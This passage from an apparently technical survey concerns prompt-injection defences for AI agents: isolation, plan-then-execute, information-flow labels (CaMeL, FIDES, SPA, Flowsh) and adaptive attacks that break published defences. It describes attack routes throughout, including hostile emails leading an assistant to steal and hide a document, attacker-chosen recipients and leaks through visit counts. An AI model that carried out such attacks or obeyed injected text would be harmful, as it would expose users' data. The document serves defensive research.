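Each of the four assistants Pirch and colleagues studied shares one context between its tools but has some sandboxing. NemoClaw runs the whole assistant inside a sandbox, while OpenClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot have partial sandboxes.

The researchers tried 16 attacks, with up to three attempts at each. Some came from a person who was allowed to message the assistant and others from a malicious skill. The table shows how many succeeded, leaving out attacks that did not apply to a particular assistant:

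| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and settings that a sandbox should protect | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Unauthorised messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| All attacks, including those on tool calls and logs | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

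NemoClaw's sandbox blocked four of the five attacks it was meant to block, but none of the five attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory. All four assistants sent an unsolicited message to an outside account when an attacker asked them to.

These results come from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B, and changing the model affected some assistants more than others. With GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded, although the researchers did not rework them for the new model. The number of successful attacks on IronClaw fell only from seven to six. Many of the attacks were direct requests from a person, so the table is weak evidence of how often text hidden in a document would work.

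Pirch and colleagues recommend giving each tool call its own context, containing only the data it needs, with defined channels for input and output. IsolateGPT, an older research system, already worked roughly this way.

### IsolateGPT

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) describes a system that gives every application its own compartment, called a spoke, with a separate model and memory. A central hub connects the spokes. Ordinary code in both the hub and the spokes passes the messages, so no model communicates directly with another.

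Suppose the user asks for an email to John Doe with the annual report attached from a cloud drive.

1. A planning model in the hub reads the request and the descriptions of the installed applications. It chooses the email application for the task and lists the cloud drive as a helper.
2. The hub starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and any data it needs.
3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file. It asks the hub for that function without knowing which application provides it.
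4. The hub replies with the format that the request and the response must follow.
5. The email spoke sends its request in that format. The hub shows it to the user, with a warning if the hub's own plan did not include this exchange.
6. If the user agrees, the drive spoke finds the file and returns it in the agreed format. The user approves this transfer too.
7. The email spoke asks the user to confirm before it sends the message, because sending cannot be undone.

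The fixed formats let ordinary code reject malformed messages. A field that accepts only a date or a whole number cannot hold an instruction. Because free-text fields can, the design also relies on user approval. An exchange between two applications can require three approvals, though users can grant lasting permission.

In one demonstration, the user wanted to compare fares from two ride-hailing applications, one of which told the model to add $10 to its competitor's price. The attack worked when both applications shared a context but failed in IsolateGPT, where the malicious application's instructions reached only its own spoke. In another demonstration, a hostile email told the assistant to take a sensitive document from the user's drive. The system without isolation sent the document out and deleted the emails that would have revealed the theft, while IsolateGPT went no further than asking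 for permission.

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks, 1,054 from InjecAgent and 544 new ones aimed at data stored in the system. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a request for the user's permission, always with a warning. The success rate in IsolateGPT would therefore depend on the user, from zero if they refused every suspicious request to as much as 7.6% if they approved them all. The tests involved no real users and did not measure how often the warning appears on legitimate requests, which matters because people will learn to ignore a warning they see often.

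The warning appears only when the request doesn't match the hub's plan. Li and colleagues' companion tools may have got past IsolateGPT because they look useful enough to be included in that plan from the start.

IsolateGPT completed ordinary tasks as well as the system without isolation. Both systems correctly answered all 40 queries that used one application or several independent ones, and 95% of the 21 in which applications had to work together. The sample is too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

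The design does not try to stop an attack that stays inside one application. An email application that both reads and sends messages has a single spoke, so a hostile message could lead its model to include one correspondent's private information in a reply to another. The only safeguard would be the confirmation before sending.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work by trust instead of by application. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores untrusted text under variable names, and the privileged model receives only those names.

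If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model outputs a command for the controller to fetch the email and store it as variable 1, then another to summarize variable 1. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the summary as variable 2. The privileged model then outputs a command to show variable 2 to the user. An instruction in the email can distort the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which is the one that can trigger actions.

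Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a later feature accidentally shows untrusted text to the privileged model. An attacker can also use the summary to deceive the user, for example by persuading them to paste private data into the attacker's website. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system also checks where data goes at each step, and Willison later welcomed it for addressing a flaw in his design.

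*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes six designs, including the dual-LLM design. All six follow the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. According to the paper, general-purpose assistants built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so all six designs give up some flexibility.

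| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model chooses |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything | The content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that item |
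| Dual LLM | The planner handles what the reader returns only as variables | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and reading models | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | The query, if the user's prompt contained hostile text |

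Context minimisation mainly protects against hostile text in the user's own message, such as a customer's attempt to talk a sales chatbot into a discount. The other patterns assume that the user's request is safe to plan from.

### Plan-then-execute

In the orchestrator's usual loop, the model picks each action from a history that includes every earlier result. Plan-then-execute divides this choice in two:

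$$(d_0, \dots, d_k) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, \delta_1, \dots, \delta_n), \qquad u_t = g_t(q, f_0, \dots, f_{t-1})$$

The model chooses the whole sequence of tools, $d_0$ to $d_k$, based on the user's request $q$ and the tool descriptions $\delta_1$ to $\delta_n$. A rule $g_t$ in the plan later sets the arguments $u_t$ and can use earlier results $f$. Untrusted results therefore cannot change which tools run or in what order. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls this control-flow integrity, a term from traditional software security.

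For the supplier task, the plan might look like this:

```
meeting = calendar.find("supplier", day="Thursday")
agenda  = documents.find("agenda", meeting.title)
email.send(to=meeting.attendees, attach=agenda)
```

The program runs only these three lines. An instruction in the invitation to share a contract with an outsider has no effect, because no step in the plan shares files. An instruction to send a second email also fails, because the plan sends only one.

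The attacker still controls the invitation's contents, so an extra address in the attendee list will still receive the agenda. The meeting's title influences which document the search returns, so a misleading title could cause the wrong file to be attached. If the user had asked for a reminder with the meeting time, a false time in the invitation would go to everyone.

How much this matters depends on how much the user specifies. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* gives the example "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The user names the recipient, so text in the calendar can alter the body of the email but, unlike in the supplier task, cannot redirect it.

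Broad tools weaken a fixed plan further. The same paper describes a file assistant that commits to two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injected instruction could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The formula also shows that tool descriptions can influence the plan, because the planner reads them. *SPA* (2026) describes another system, ACE, whose planner doesn't see the names or descriptions of the installed tools. It writes the plan using abstract tools instead, such as "something that sends email", and a later stage matches each one to an installed tool. Companion tools can still enter the plan at that stage.

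### Restricting what the reader returns

The values that flow through a plan are safer if the model that reads the data can return only certain kinds of answer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* gives another example, in which a user wants to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Ordinary code collects the files marked yes, and another model writes the email without reading the rejected ones.

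An attacker can get a hostile file marked as an invoice, but could do the same by sending a fake invoice. The hostile file cannot affect the answer about any other file. In general, an answer with $k$ permitted values gives the attacker at most $k$ outcomes to choose from, which is two for a yes-or-no question and seven for a day of the week.

Format checks help much less with an email address, because an attacker's address is as valid as a colleague's. The developer would have to restrict which addresses are acceptable, for example to the user's contacts. Free text is even harder to check. For a coding assistant, the paper suggests having the reading model convert online documentation into a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. This conversion would probably remove an injected instruction, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that make documentation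 useful.

When a restricted format won't work, the planner can pass the text along as a variable, as in Willison's design. Because the planner never sees the text, the text can't mislead it, but the planner also can't detect problems. It would email the agenda to an attendee list that contained a suspicious address. The model that reads the text can still be attacked. If it drafts a reply using both a stranger's email and a private document, the email can lead it to include the document's secrets in the draft, which the plan will then send.

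### Tasks that are hard to plan

A fixed plan has the same difficulty as a tool filter when the user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, because reading the email is the only step the planner can list with confidence.

Researchers disagree about how often a task requires an agent to choose its actions based on untrusted data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* calls it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should do so. Wang and colleagues consider such tasks widespread and judge that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed cannot handle them. Neither group measured how often people ask for such tasks.

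The problem with fixed plans is clearer in programming. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, point out that a missing software package can break a fixed plan even without an attack. Someone looking for a bug also cannot list in advance every file they will need to open. Web browsing is difficult because the basic action is a click, and its effect depends on the page. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied these designs to systems with a small set of well-defined tools, where the planner knows what each action will do.

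One solution is to put branches in the plan, such as booking an outdoor venue if the forecast is dry and an indoor one otherwise. The attacker cannot add a third option but can choose between the two by supplying a false forecast. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against attacks of this kind, using GPT-4o-mini. The strongest nearly eliminated attacks that made the model switch to an unauthorised tool, but false facts and altered arguments still often worked. None of the eight used a complete fixed plan, but a branching plan would have the same weakness because its conditions depend on what the reading model reports.

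*ActGuard* (2026) proposes planning only one step ahead. With each action, the model also predicts which tools it might reasonably need next. If its next choice is not among them, the system examines that choice more closely instead of blocking it automatically. The prediction comes before the newest tool result, so text in that result cannot influence it. However, an attacker's instruction in an earlier result, such as one from two steps before, could still influence both the prediction and the action.

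*PlanGuard* (2026) lets the assistant work freely and compares its actions with those of a planner that never sees outside text. A second model then judges the actions' arguments, where an attacker might place instructions to mislead it. The paper argues that strict formats would usually reject such text in a date or currency field. The text would still be accepted in the body of an email.

Xiang and colleagues propose letting the plan change during the task, subject to approval. One model drafts the plan and a policy of permitted actions, and a second model reviews every proposed change to either. The second model sees only a short structured description of the change, never the web page or error message that prompted it. This gives an attacker less room to manipulate it, and researchers could train a model for this narrow job more easily than they could train one to resist every possible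 text. This is a position paper and does not test the design.

Some decisions would still be hard even for a perfect approver. Suppose online instructions tell a coding assistant to install a package that looks relevant but is malicious. The step fits the task, and people often follow such instructions without checking them. Xiang and colleagues conclude that these cases may need a person's judgement or a company rule about which packages to trust.

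### The cost for one tool and for many

IsolateGPT's timings allow a direct comparison between systems with one application and systems with several:

| Queries | Average time without isolation | With IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No application (42) | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One application (20) | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several independent applications (20) | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
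| Several applications working together (21) | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Without isolation, queries took about as long with several independent applications as with one, so nearly all the difference in the last column comes from isolation. The delay also grew with the number of applications. For independent applications, it averaged 6.5 seconds with fewer than three and 69 seconds with ten or more, though each average covers only two queries.

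Wu and colleagues report that the increase was under 30% for three-quarters of all queries. That figure depends heavily on the mix of queries, 60% of which used one application or none. A busy office assistant's queries would be more like those in the slower rows.

Most of the extra time went on planning and retrieving stored data, which every spoke has to do for itself. The test started each spoke from scratch, so a system that kept them running would be faster. But the timings leave out the time a user would spend reading permission requests, because the researchers approved them all automatically. On a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run.

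The web-page summariser has most of this isolation by default. Its program fixes the plan, its model cannot call tools, and its context contains only one page. The developer could also sandbox the code that fetches the page, which would require no extra model calls.

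## Tracking where data came from

A fixed plan stops the supplier's invitation from adding steps to the task, but it still passes values from one tool to the next, and an attacker may have written some of them. Information flow control tracks those values. The program labels each piece of data by origin and sensitivity, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and checks them before an action takes effect. Computer scientists developed the theory in the 1970s.

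### Labels and how they combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two-part labels. The integrity part records whether an untrusted person could have influenced the data, and the confidentiality part records who may read it. We can write a label as $(t, R)$, where $t$ is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data, and $R$ is the set of permitted readers.

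When the program mixes two pieces of data, the result gets the more cautious value of each part:

$$(t_1, R_1) \sqcup (t_2, R_2) = (\min(t_1, t_2),\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

When a system combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both inputs are, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read it. The same rule applies when a model combines the data, so a summary of a stranger's email is as untrusted as the email, however harmless it looks.

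Before an action, the program makes two checks. Let $t_c$ be the trust value of the call, which covers the decision to make it and any arguments that must be trusted. If the call would send data with permitted readers $R$ to a set of recipients $S$, it can go ahead only when

$$t_c = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad S \subseteq R$$

The second check alone doesn't stop an injection, but it limits what a successful one can leak. With only the first check, private data could still go to someone without permission to read it. Costa and colleagues argue that we can assume the user intended this, because no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

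### A web page and a private document in one email

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to compare the prices on a supplier's web page with the company's confidential price list and email the comparison to a colleague, Priya.

| Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Supplier's web page | No | Anyone |
| Company price list | Yes | The user, Priya and Tom |
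| Comparison of the two | No | The user, Priya and Tom |

The comparison inherits low trust from the web page and a short list of permitted readers from the price list. If an instruction on the page leads the model to send the comparison to an outsider, the request fails both the trust check and the reader check.

The program also blocks the email to Priya, even though the user asked for it. She is allowed to read the comparison, but the model decided to send it after the page had entered the context, so the decision is untrusted. The program can't determine whether the model was following the user or the page. To allow the email, the system has to keep the page out of the context of the model that chooses the action. The decision and Priya's address then remain trusted, and a policy can accept untrusted text in the body of the message.

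### Fixed routes and changing ones

Tracking adds little to the web-page summariser. Its data always takes the same route, from the page to the model to the user, so the labels would be the same every time. The developer can work them out in advance and write a fixed rule, such as removing outside links from every summary.

In the office assistant, the route depends on what the model decides. Before any call to an acting tool, the context may contain results from any of the $2^4 = 16$ combinations of the four reading tools, which makes 48 situations across the three acting tools. The same call can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching a public web address, which is usually harmless unless the address contains confidential data. A fixed permission can only allow or block the site. Progent's rules can examine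 the address, but as Narisetty and colleagues point out, Progent does not track where the data in an argument came from.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds tracking of where data came from to the dual-LLM design. This fixes a flaw that Willison explained in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In the dual-LLM design, an instruction in untrusted text can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, which the planner will then use.

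For the price comparison, CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.
3. When the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a second model that has no tools and must answer in a specified format.
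4. The answer inherits the tags of everything that went into it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that examines the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

The program might look like this:

```
page       = web.read("supplier.example/prices")
our_prices = documents.find("price list")
comparison = ask_reader("Compare the prices", page, our_prices)
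email.send(to="priya@company.example", body=comparison)
```

The user supplied Priya's address, and she has permission to read the price list, so a policy that checks both conditions would allow the email. If the program had taken the address from the page, the address would carry the page's tag, and the same policy would block the email or ask the user.

The second model can be smaller than the planner because its job is easier. Willison notes that it could run on the user's own computer, so the company providing the planner would never see the private documents.

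### What CaMeL's guarantee covers

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, which may come from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

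The guarantee covers actions, in that untrusted text cannot change which steps the program contains and tagged values can reach a tool only if the tool's policy allows them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports this with a formal model of CaMeL-style labels, in which changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted.

But a policy can check the wrong thing even when the data is labeled correctly. In an example from the same paper, the email policy requires a trusted subject and body but accepts a recipient that a model extracted from an untrusted email, so whoever wrote that email could choose where the message goes. The guarantee also doesn't cover misleading text, as Narisetty and colleagues note, so Priya could still receive a false comparison.

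### How FIDES works

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the orchestrator's usual loop. Its planner chooses one action at a time and can read trusted results along the way. FIDES keeps a label for the planner's context and compares it with the label of each new result. If adding a result would make the context less trusted or more confidential, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can do this for single fields, so the planner might see an email's date but not its subject or body.

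The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool without reading it. It can also ask an isolated model a question about the value, and the answer goes into a new variable. Or it can read the value itself, but its context then takes on the value's label, which may rule out later actions.

Costa and colleagues reduce the cost of inspection by recording how much information an answer can hold. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create an event if there is one:

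1. The planner fetches the emails, and the program hides their contents.
2. The planner asks the isolated model whether there is a meeting request, and allows only yes or no.
3. The planner inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and attendees into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The answer in step 3 is untrusted, but a policy can let the planner act on it because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. An attacker could still create a false event or hide a real request.

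*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the dual-LLM design, because both keep untrusted data out of the planner's context. CaMeL writes the whole program before any tool runs, whereas FIDES can change its plan after a trusted result, or after an untrusted one if the policy allows the risk. CaMeL also has a separate policy function for each tool, while FIDES mostly applies general rules about trust and who may read the data.

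### Results for FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary planner, 20 times with a tool filter, and 21 times with FIDES's hidden variables but no policy checks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or the ordinary planner.

The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding values made the system more useful under those checks:

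| Tasks completed without an attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary planner with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline result, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, comes from running both with the same checks. Averaged across the four suites, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks with checks, while the basic planner completed 42% with checks and 84% without them.

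Much of the loss occurred because GPT-4o had difficulty using variables. Without checks, hiding values lowered performance by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o but only 6.3 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Other failures were intentional. Many banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, but once it reads the file, the context is too untrusted to allow a payment.

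The count of zero successful attacks depends on two choices. First, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers inspected them and judged that they were not real breaches. Second, the researchers labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave a clear baseline, but it meant no attack could enter through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. The tested version also left out the restricted answer formats, so the experiment did not measure the one-bit method in the meeting example.

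### SPA and data that outlasts a request

Labels have to last as long as the data they describe. *SPA* gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker put their own account number on the invoice, Tuesday's plan can match what the user wanted and still send the money to the attacker.

SPA stores each result as a value, a label, and a description of what the value represents. On Tuesday, the planner sees only the description and writes a complete plan. Ordinary code then checks every flow in the plan before any tool runs. If the plan retrieves the account number, the program restores Monday's label along with it, and the payment fails the check because the number is untrusted.

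On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, turning on this check reduced attack success from 0.4% to 0.0% but also reduced utility from 53.0% to 29.0%. SPA's fixed plan had already blocked almost all of the 949 attacks, so the check stopped only four more. Utility fell this much partly because SPA requires every argument of a call to meet the tool's trust level, so one untrusted argument is enough to reject the whole plan. The researchers suggest setting a separate requirement for each argument, which would let an email have untrusted text in its body but not an untrusted recipient.

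They also split AgentDojo's tasks into several requests to test memory. The check reduced attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%, and utility fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The assistant could still reuse its earlier work, since later plans retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed.

This is weak evidence about delayed attacks. Even when the researchers let later planners read the stored values directly, attack success was only 0.6%, and they acknowledge that AgentDojo's attack text was not designed to take effect during a later request. Most of it is meant to add actions, which a fixed plan prevents. Labels should help most when an attack puts a false account number in an otherwise correct payment, and the benchmark hardly tests this.

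### Flowsh and the command shell

A command shell is difficult to label because the text of a command may not show which files a script will open or which sites it will contact. Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, therefore monitors the command while it runs.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, starting with the label of the model's context. A monitor records every file the command opens, and a proxy records every site it contacts. Flowsh combines the labels of these sources into one label for the whole command. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them or, if they would break a policy, asks the user. The proxy checks each network request before sending it, because data can't be recalled once a server has it. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so a file from an untrusted site is still marked untrusted when a later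 command opens it.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each, and on 19 attacks based on those tasks. They made the worst-case assumption that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after it read the attack text. In one set of runs, an ideal approver refused every malicious call. In another, there was no approver, and Flowsh blocked anything that would have needed approval.

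| Protection | Tasks completed with approver | Requests per completed task | Tasks completed without approver | Attacks that succeeded without approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels on the model's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

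Compared with the lax sandbox, Flowsh reduced approval requests by a factor of 5.8 on these tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, but its completion rate was 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first approval request was for the attack itself. This could make approval more reliable, since users approve about 93% of requests from Anthropic's coding assistant, according to an Anthropic finding cited by Kim and colleagues. But the study had no human approvers, so it is unknown whether people would use the extra information well.

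Flowsh still often needs a person to approve actions in tasks that involve both untrusted and confidential data, which come closest to the lethal trifecta. Without an approver, it completed just six of 27 such runs, compared with all 24 runs that involved only trusted data or only public data. With an approver, it completed 21 of the 27, with about 2.5 approval requests each.

The monitoring also slows the system down. A shell call took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. Flowsh is conservative by design and counts a file as read even if the command only opened it, so some of its requests concern data that had no effect on the action.

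### Labels that spread

Labels only become more restrictive under the combination rule, so a long task tends to end with everything labeled untrusted and confidential. Researchers call this label creep. If each tool result independently has a one in five chance of being untrusted, a context that holds every result has a 64% chance of still being trusted after two results, but only a 21% chance after seven. Tracking helps an orchestrator more than a short pipeline, but label creep also limits the orchestrator more.

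Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated the problem without a language model. They generated random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, divided them among five agents and counted how many calls ran under a sensitive label. They treated any excess over a system where agents that need each other's results communicate directly as avoidable. The avoidable share grew with the number of calls. In a 20-call task with four sensitive calls, it was about five percentage points when all messages went through a central orchestrator, because the labels spread through the orchestrator.

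Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents and using more agents each reduced the spread, but more direct links between agents mean more connections to monitor. None of these designs eliminated the spread. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. The simulation counted restricted calls rather than failed tasks, so five points may overstate or understate the practical loss.

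FIDES can relax a label through yes-or-no answers. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced a call and keeps only their labels. Using the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of label creep, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. In its tests, no attack call got past the integrity policy, but a system that relies on an estimate can no longer guarantee that every untrusted influence will leave a label.

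### Wrong labels and pasted text

The checks are reliable only if the first label on each piece of data is correct. Anything the user pastes in counts as trusted, even if a stranger wrote it. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if a developer forgot to label it. Flowsh lets the administrator choose the default, and its example configuration treats unlabelled files as untrusted and private. This setting is safer but can produce more approval requests.

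Tallam and Miller propose screening the user's message for suspicious phrases and tagging every value that comes from an uploaded file. Tagging is the stronger measure because the program knows which text came from a file. Screening has the same weakness as other filters, and the program cannot tell who wrote text pasted into the message box.

Labels can also be too coarse. Flowsh gives everything from one site the same label, although a site such as GitHub hosts work by both trusted colleagues and strangers. FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so its guarantee would not cover the calculator whose description redirected emails.

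### Leaks through the choice of steps

Data can leak even if no tool sends it. Suppose the assistant looks up a public web page once for every customer on a confidential list. The site's owner can count the visits to learn how many customers are on the list. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks through error messages and the time a step takes. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their system.

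FIDES allows this risk and guarantees only that data won't flow directly to the wrong place. Costa and colleagues argue that complete protection would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the assistant had read something secret. SPA gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the data that controls it, so it could reject the repeated visits in advance, but it would also reject harmless steps that depend on private data. Tallam and Miller suggest capping the number of repetitions, or combining the requests into one so that the count reveals less.

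### The work of writing policies

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users must specify and maintain the policies that determine what each label permits. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to do this. Tallam and Miller expect separate policy functions to become inconsistent and hard to audit in a company with hundreds of tools, so they recommend shared rules in three tiers. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changing the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and payments or outside emails would need full checks and strong approval. They did not test whether CaMeL would remain secure under these rules.

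SPA's uniform rule takes less work because the administrator only assigns trust and confidentiality levels to each tool, but such a simple rule can reduce utility, and SPA's utility is low. CaMeL's functions can be more precise, although each one examines only a single call as it happens. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a security team whose assistant may disconnect a computer from the network only after a specialist approves. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis.

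The extension checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planner, which can add the missing approval and try again. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check can reject a safe program.

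## How defences perform against attackers who adapt

Most of the tests of Progent, CaMeL and FIDES described so far used fixed sets of attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and keep rewriting the attack until it succeeds.

### Why fixed attack sets mislead

Let $s(x)$ be the chance that attack text $x$ succeeds against a particular defence. A fixed test with $n$ texts measures an average, while an attacker looks for a maximum:

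$$\text{fixed test} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i), \qquad \text{attacker} = \max_{x \in B} s(x)$$

Here $B$ is the set of texts that the attacker has the time and money to try. Suppose a defence is tested on 1,000 texts, and it always blocks 999 of them but never blocks the other one. Its attack success rate on the test is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the unblocked text will succeed every time.

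*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some defences that had done very well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

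The word "adaptive" covers two abilities. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who know how a defence works from attackers who revise their text after an attempt fails. A test that includes only one of these abilities makes the attacker weaker than a determined person would be.

### Twelve defences that failed

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports defeating twelve published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. Most of these defences had shown rates near zero in their original evaluations.

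Of the twelve defences, three relied on prompts, for example by putting markers around text or repeating the user's request. Three trained the model on examples of attacks, four used a separate classifier to detect attacks, and two depended on a secret that the attacker supposedly didn't know. Only ten of the twelve were defences against prompt injection; the other two were designed to stop users from obtaining harmful content. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time even against the most resistant defence, a classifier called PIGuard.

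None of the twelve defences used permission scoping, isolation or data tracking. All of them relied on a model to resist or recognise an attack, whereas a rule that forbids email to strangers works even if no model notices the attack. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about how well such rules withstand adaptive attacks.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and at least one person succeeded in every challenge. Successful attacks therefore existed, but a typical attacker might not find them. The researchers caution against using the results to rank the defences, because they did not test them all on the same benchmarks.

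The strength of the attacker can matter as much as the defence. Attacks from AgentDojo's fixed set succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. When Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks, 96% succeeded. Against a small version of the same model, the best automated search by He and colleagues succeeded in only 12.5% of 40 cases. But their attacking model was also small, and the search succeeded in only 17.5% of cases even without the defence.

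*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) confirmed that models resist prompt injection less well as the attacking model gets stronger. An existing attack tool succeeded in two of 80 scenarios, while the paper's own attacker succeeded in six with a budget of 25 queries. A claim that a defence withstood adaptive attacks therefore means little unless it specifies the attacker and the number of attempts.

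*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. The only defence that did not leak, in 15,000 attacks, was application code that checked each answer before the user received it. The test suited this defence, because code can search an answer for a known secret more easily than it can judge whether an email is going to the right people.

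### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent's rules, which ordinary code enforces on each tool call, would hold against an adaptive attack. They used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B both to run the assistant and to write the rules. In each of three AgentDojo suites, they ran the first eight user tasks and all the injection tasks. They left out the Travel suite because the model got stuck in long loops.

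Progent's most obvious weak point is the model that updates its rules after reading tool results. The researchers wrote one attack by hand that tried to make this model permit the harmful call. They ran the whole experiment three times and averaged the results:

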